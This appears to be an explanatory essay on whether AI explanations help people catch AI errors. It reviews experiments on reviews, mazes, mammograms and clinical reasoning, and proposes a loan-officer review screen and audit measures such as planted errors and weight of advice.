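An explanation might help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that most earlier studies could not show this, because their AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one of these studies, on predicting loan defaults, people with an AI's help closed about 68% of the gap between their unaided performance and the AI's, but the AI alone would have done better.

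Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Two tasks involved deciding whether a review was positive or negative, and the third used questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the answer reached 88%.

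People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results on any of the tasks. The explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains from accepting right answers and the losses from accepting wrong ones roughly cancelled out.

The researchers also tried showing the case for the second-best answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases but were not significantly more accurate overall. A loan officer has the same difficulty if he distrusts a refusal but can't tell what is wrong with it.

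*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on yes-or-no decisions. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people without any support, by 0.52 standard deviations. Compared with AI advice alone, the explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations. If loan officers' scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, these effects would be about 5 points and 1 point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, explanations added 0.05 standard deviations, which Haag could not distinguish from zero.

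In Haag's studies, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people made decisions. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals of −0.02. The studies did not measure how well people challenged decisions about themselves, so counterfactuals could still help an applicant do that.

More recent evidence on generative AI is slightly more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. The improvement was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But those experiments may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants, so this is weaker evidence than Haag's about what an explanation adds.

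In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the two alone. AI agents did most of this analysis, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

### How a fluent reason discourages checking

One proposed cause of overreliance is that checking an AI decision takes effort and accepting it takes almost none. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task from scratch, many people will accept the decision without doing either. A fluent explanation may make people even less likely to check, because readers can treat good prose as a sign of competence.

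Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions, along with answers from an invented language model called Theta. Each answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The researchers define an explanation as details that support the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. The loan agent's rationale is an explanation in this sense.

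Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when they saw an explanation, sources, or both. The agent's sentence about irregular income could therefore stop the loan officer from asking about the overtime, even if the sentence had nothing to do with how the agent chose the figure.

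Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on the wrong answers in these cases. Software that tidies up the agent's text before the bank officer reads it may therefore remove a useful warning.

Besides effort and fluency, people may also rely on an AI to avoid responsibility, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. If a loan officer overturns a refusal and the applicant defaults, others may blame the officer, whereas an officer who confirms the refusal can point to the score. A better explanation would not remove this reason to confirm the refusal.

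### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations reduce overreliance if they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path to that exit highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

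In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, presumably because following a line is much easier than solving such a maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this never accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

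The written directions did not increase overreliance, unlike the explanations in the study by Kim and colleagues. The results may differ because a list of turns does little to persuade the reader, but the tasks also had little in common.

The maze is a favourable case because anyone can find the mistake from the highlighted path and the walls alone. Shapley values, which take the income on the form as given, would not lead the officer to the missing overtime. Software can mark an error in blue only if it can locate it, and for the loan it would have to compare the form with the payslip.

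Another approach is to force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study found that such measures led people to accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so officers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a bank's screen.

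### Professionals

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review adds that the studies it found had not directly tested whether fluent text from a language model makes this effect worse.

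*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar result from a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate than usual when the AI was wrong. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, which fits the explanation based on effort.

Professionals can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Much better models have come out since, so the gap may be different now.

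Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether physicians simply copied the assessments that a chatbot had prepared. Copying should have made their notes differ from those of physicians without the chatbot, but a classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This is good evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians checked the assessments, because the notes would look the same if they had ignored them.

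### A screen for the loan officer

These results suggest that the officer should do a short check of his own before he sees any reasons. For the refused loan, it could work like this:

1. The screen shows the payslip, and the officer types in the monthly income. He cannot yet see the agent's figure, the score or the red mark.
2. Ordinary code compares his €2,900 with the agent's €2,400 and flags the difference.
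3. The screen shows the paragraph of the income guideline that covers overtime, and the officer decides which figure is right.
4. If he changes the income, the scoring model runs again, and he sees the new score of 0.09 next to the old 0.14.
5. He can open the Shapley values and the agent's rationale if he wants them. A label identifies the rationale as text that the agent wrote.

The first step follows the third apartment experiment, in which people made their own estimates first. The flag has the same purpose as the note about the unusual apartment. The design also gives the person and the software different jobs. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that did this, though they can't say whether the division of work caused them.

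Typing in the income uses up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save the bank. If doing this for every application takes too long, the bank could require it for all marked refusals and a random sample of the rest. The bank also has to give officers a reason to check, because an officer who has to clear 100 files a day will probably look for the fastest way through any screen. It should therefore test the design on its own officers, with their normal workload, before relying on it.

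### Measuring whether review is real

An audit trail may show that an officer confirmed 95% of the refusals the rule marked. This could mean that he rarely reads the files, or that the refusals are nearly always right. Overturning some refusals doesn't prove that he reads the files either. Suppose two officers each handle 1,000 marked refusals, of which 50 are wrong. Officer A reads the files. Officer B never opens one and overturns 5% of the refusals at random to look conscientious.

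| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals confirmed | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong refusals overturned, out of 50 | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Correct refusals overturned, out of 950 | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Overreliance | 20% | about 95% |

To tell them apart, the bank needs cases in which it knows the right answer. It can mix invented applications into the queue, some with a planted error such as missing overtime and some without, and count how many errors each officer finds and how many correct refusals he overturns. It needs a fair number of planted errors, because an officer who misses one in ten still has a 35% chance of finding all of them if there are 10 (0.9¹⁰), but only a 4% chance if there are 30.

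Planted errors only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of, so the bank should also take a random sample of confirmed refusals and have a second officer decide them from the documents, without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. If the two officers disagree, a senior colleague can work out who was right.

A third measure is the weight of advice, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used in their third experiment:

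|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is the estimate afterwards. If the officer first puts the applicant's risk at 0.08, sees the model's 0.14 and moves to 0.11, the weight is 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5. If he moves all the way to 0.14, the weight is 1. A high weight is harmless when the model is right, so the bank should calculate the weight separately for the files with planted errors. If it is just as high for those files, the officer is following the score without checking what went into it.

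It is easier to record how long a reviewer spent on a file and which documents they opened, but these records can only reveal that a review didn't happen, and can't prove that the reviewer really considered the case.

### Auditors and investigators

In the experiments on apartments, reviews and mazes, people saw an AI's prediction and judged one case at a time. The results do not show whether an auditor with full decision records finds more errors than one with a simple log.

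Readers need a fuller record to find some errors, such as the missing overtime. But more detail can make it harder to notice what is unusual, as it seems to have done in the apartment experiments. There may also be too much to read, as there was for METR's investigators when they examined the attack on Hugging Face.

A bank could test whether full decision records help auditors more than ordinary logs do. It would give two groups of auditors the same 40 past decisions, ten of them with planted errors, with full records for one group and ordinary logs for the other. It would count the errors found, the false alarms and the hours spent. The hours matter because an auditor who takes five times as long over each file can check only a fifth as many.
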